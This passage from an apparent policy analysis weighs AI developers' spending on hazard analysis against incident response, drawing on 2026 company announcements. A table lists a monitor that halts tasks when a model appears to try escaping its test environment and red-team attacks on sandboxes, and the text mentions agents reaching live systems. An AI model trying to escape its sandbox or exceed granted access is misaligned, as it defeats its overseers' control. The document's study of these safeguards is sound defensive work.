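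They also state that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that researchers had predicted some of them for years. This counts against the view that AI's risks are too hard to identify before deployment. It also exposes a flaw in the model, which assumes that spending on analysis always lowers the chance of failure. Finding a hazard helps only if someone then removes it, so a company with a long list of known, unrepaired weaknesses should pay for repairs before more searching or a larger response team.

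The Singapore Consensus lists research priorities that its contributors agreed on, but they did not agree on how to rank them, so it does not support any particular split of resources between hazard analysis and incident response.

### What developers have done

Public statements since the summer of 2026 show what two leading developers chose to do, though not what it cost.

| Company | What it did | Mainly analysis or response |
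|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work | Unclear |
| Anthropic | Blocked outgoing traffic from its computing clusters by default and gave fewer people standing access to model weights | Analysis |
| Anthropic | Built a monitor that ends a task and alerts a person if a model appears to be trying to escape its test environment | Both |
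| Anthropic | Required outside testers to verify that their sandboxes are isolated before every evaluation | Analysis |
| OpenAI | Set a 30-minute limit for resolving alerts, after which the activity pauses automatically | Both |
| OpenAI | Paused training after the July and September incidents | Response |
| OpenAI | Used the September pause to have agents attack its sandboxes | Analysis |

Anthropic began transferring 150 engineers in April, according to Fortune (2026), although ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* lists the move among the changes the company announced on 31 August. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* describes the transfers as temporary and part of an earlier security push. Anthropic did not begin the review that uncovered its incidents until 23 July, so the first transfers cannot have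 been a response to them. The reports do not give the number of engineers who work on hazard analysis or incident response, or how long the transfers lasted.

Anthropic also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which lists four areas where it needs to improve quickly: security, safeguards against misuse, alignment, and policy. Anthropic describes the first three in terms of preventing theft, misuse and harmful behaviour, and the fourth in terms of helping governments manage AI risks. Incident response has no separate heading, although individual goals may include it. ITPro reports that the company also planned an independent review by METR, which would be spending on learning from the incidents.

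OpenAI's September pause shows why it is hard to classify spending as either hazard analysis or incident response. Stopping the runs was a response, but the company used the time to search for weaknesses, and finding them will make later failures less likely. In the model, response should get a larger share of resources when responding to incidents improves analysis, as it did here.

No public figure shows how either company divides its safety budget between analysis and response. The announcements give numbers of engineers, minutes and days, but not how much the pauses idled computers or delayed products. Laws in California and the EU require companies to report serious incidents, but these reports do not show how many people were available to respond.

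An assessor with access to a company can ask for the missing numbers. These are the staff hours spent last quarter on testing for hazards, repairing the weaknesses found, monitoring, and investigating incidents, the number of trained people on call at night, and the number of days of lost training the schedule allows for. If the schedule allows for none, anyone who wants to stop a run will have to argue for delaying a release.
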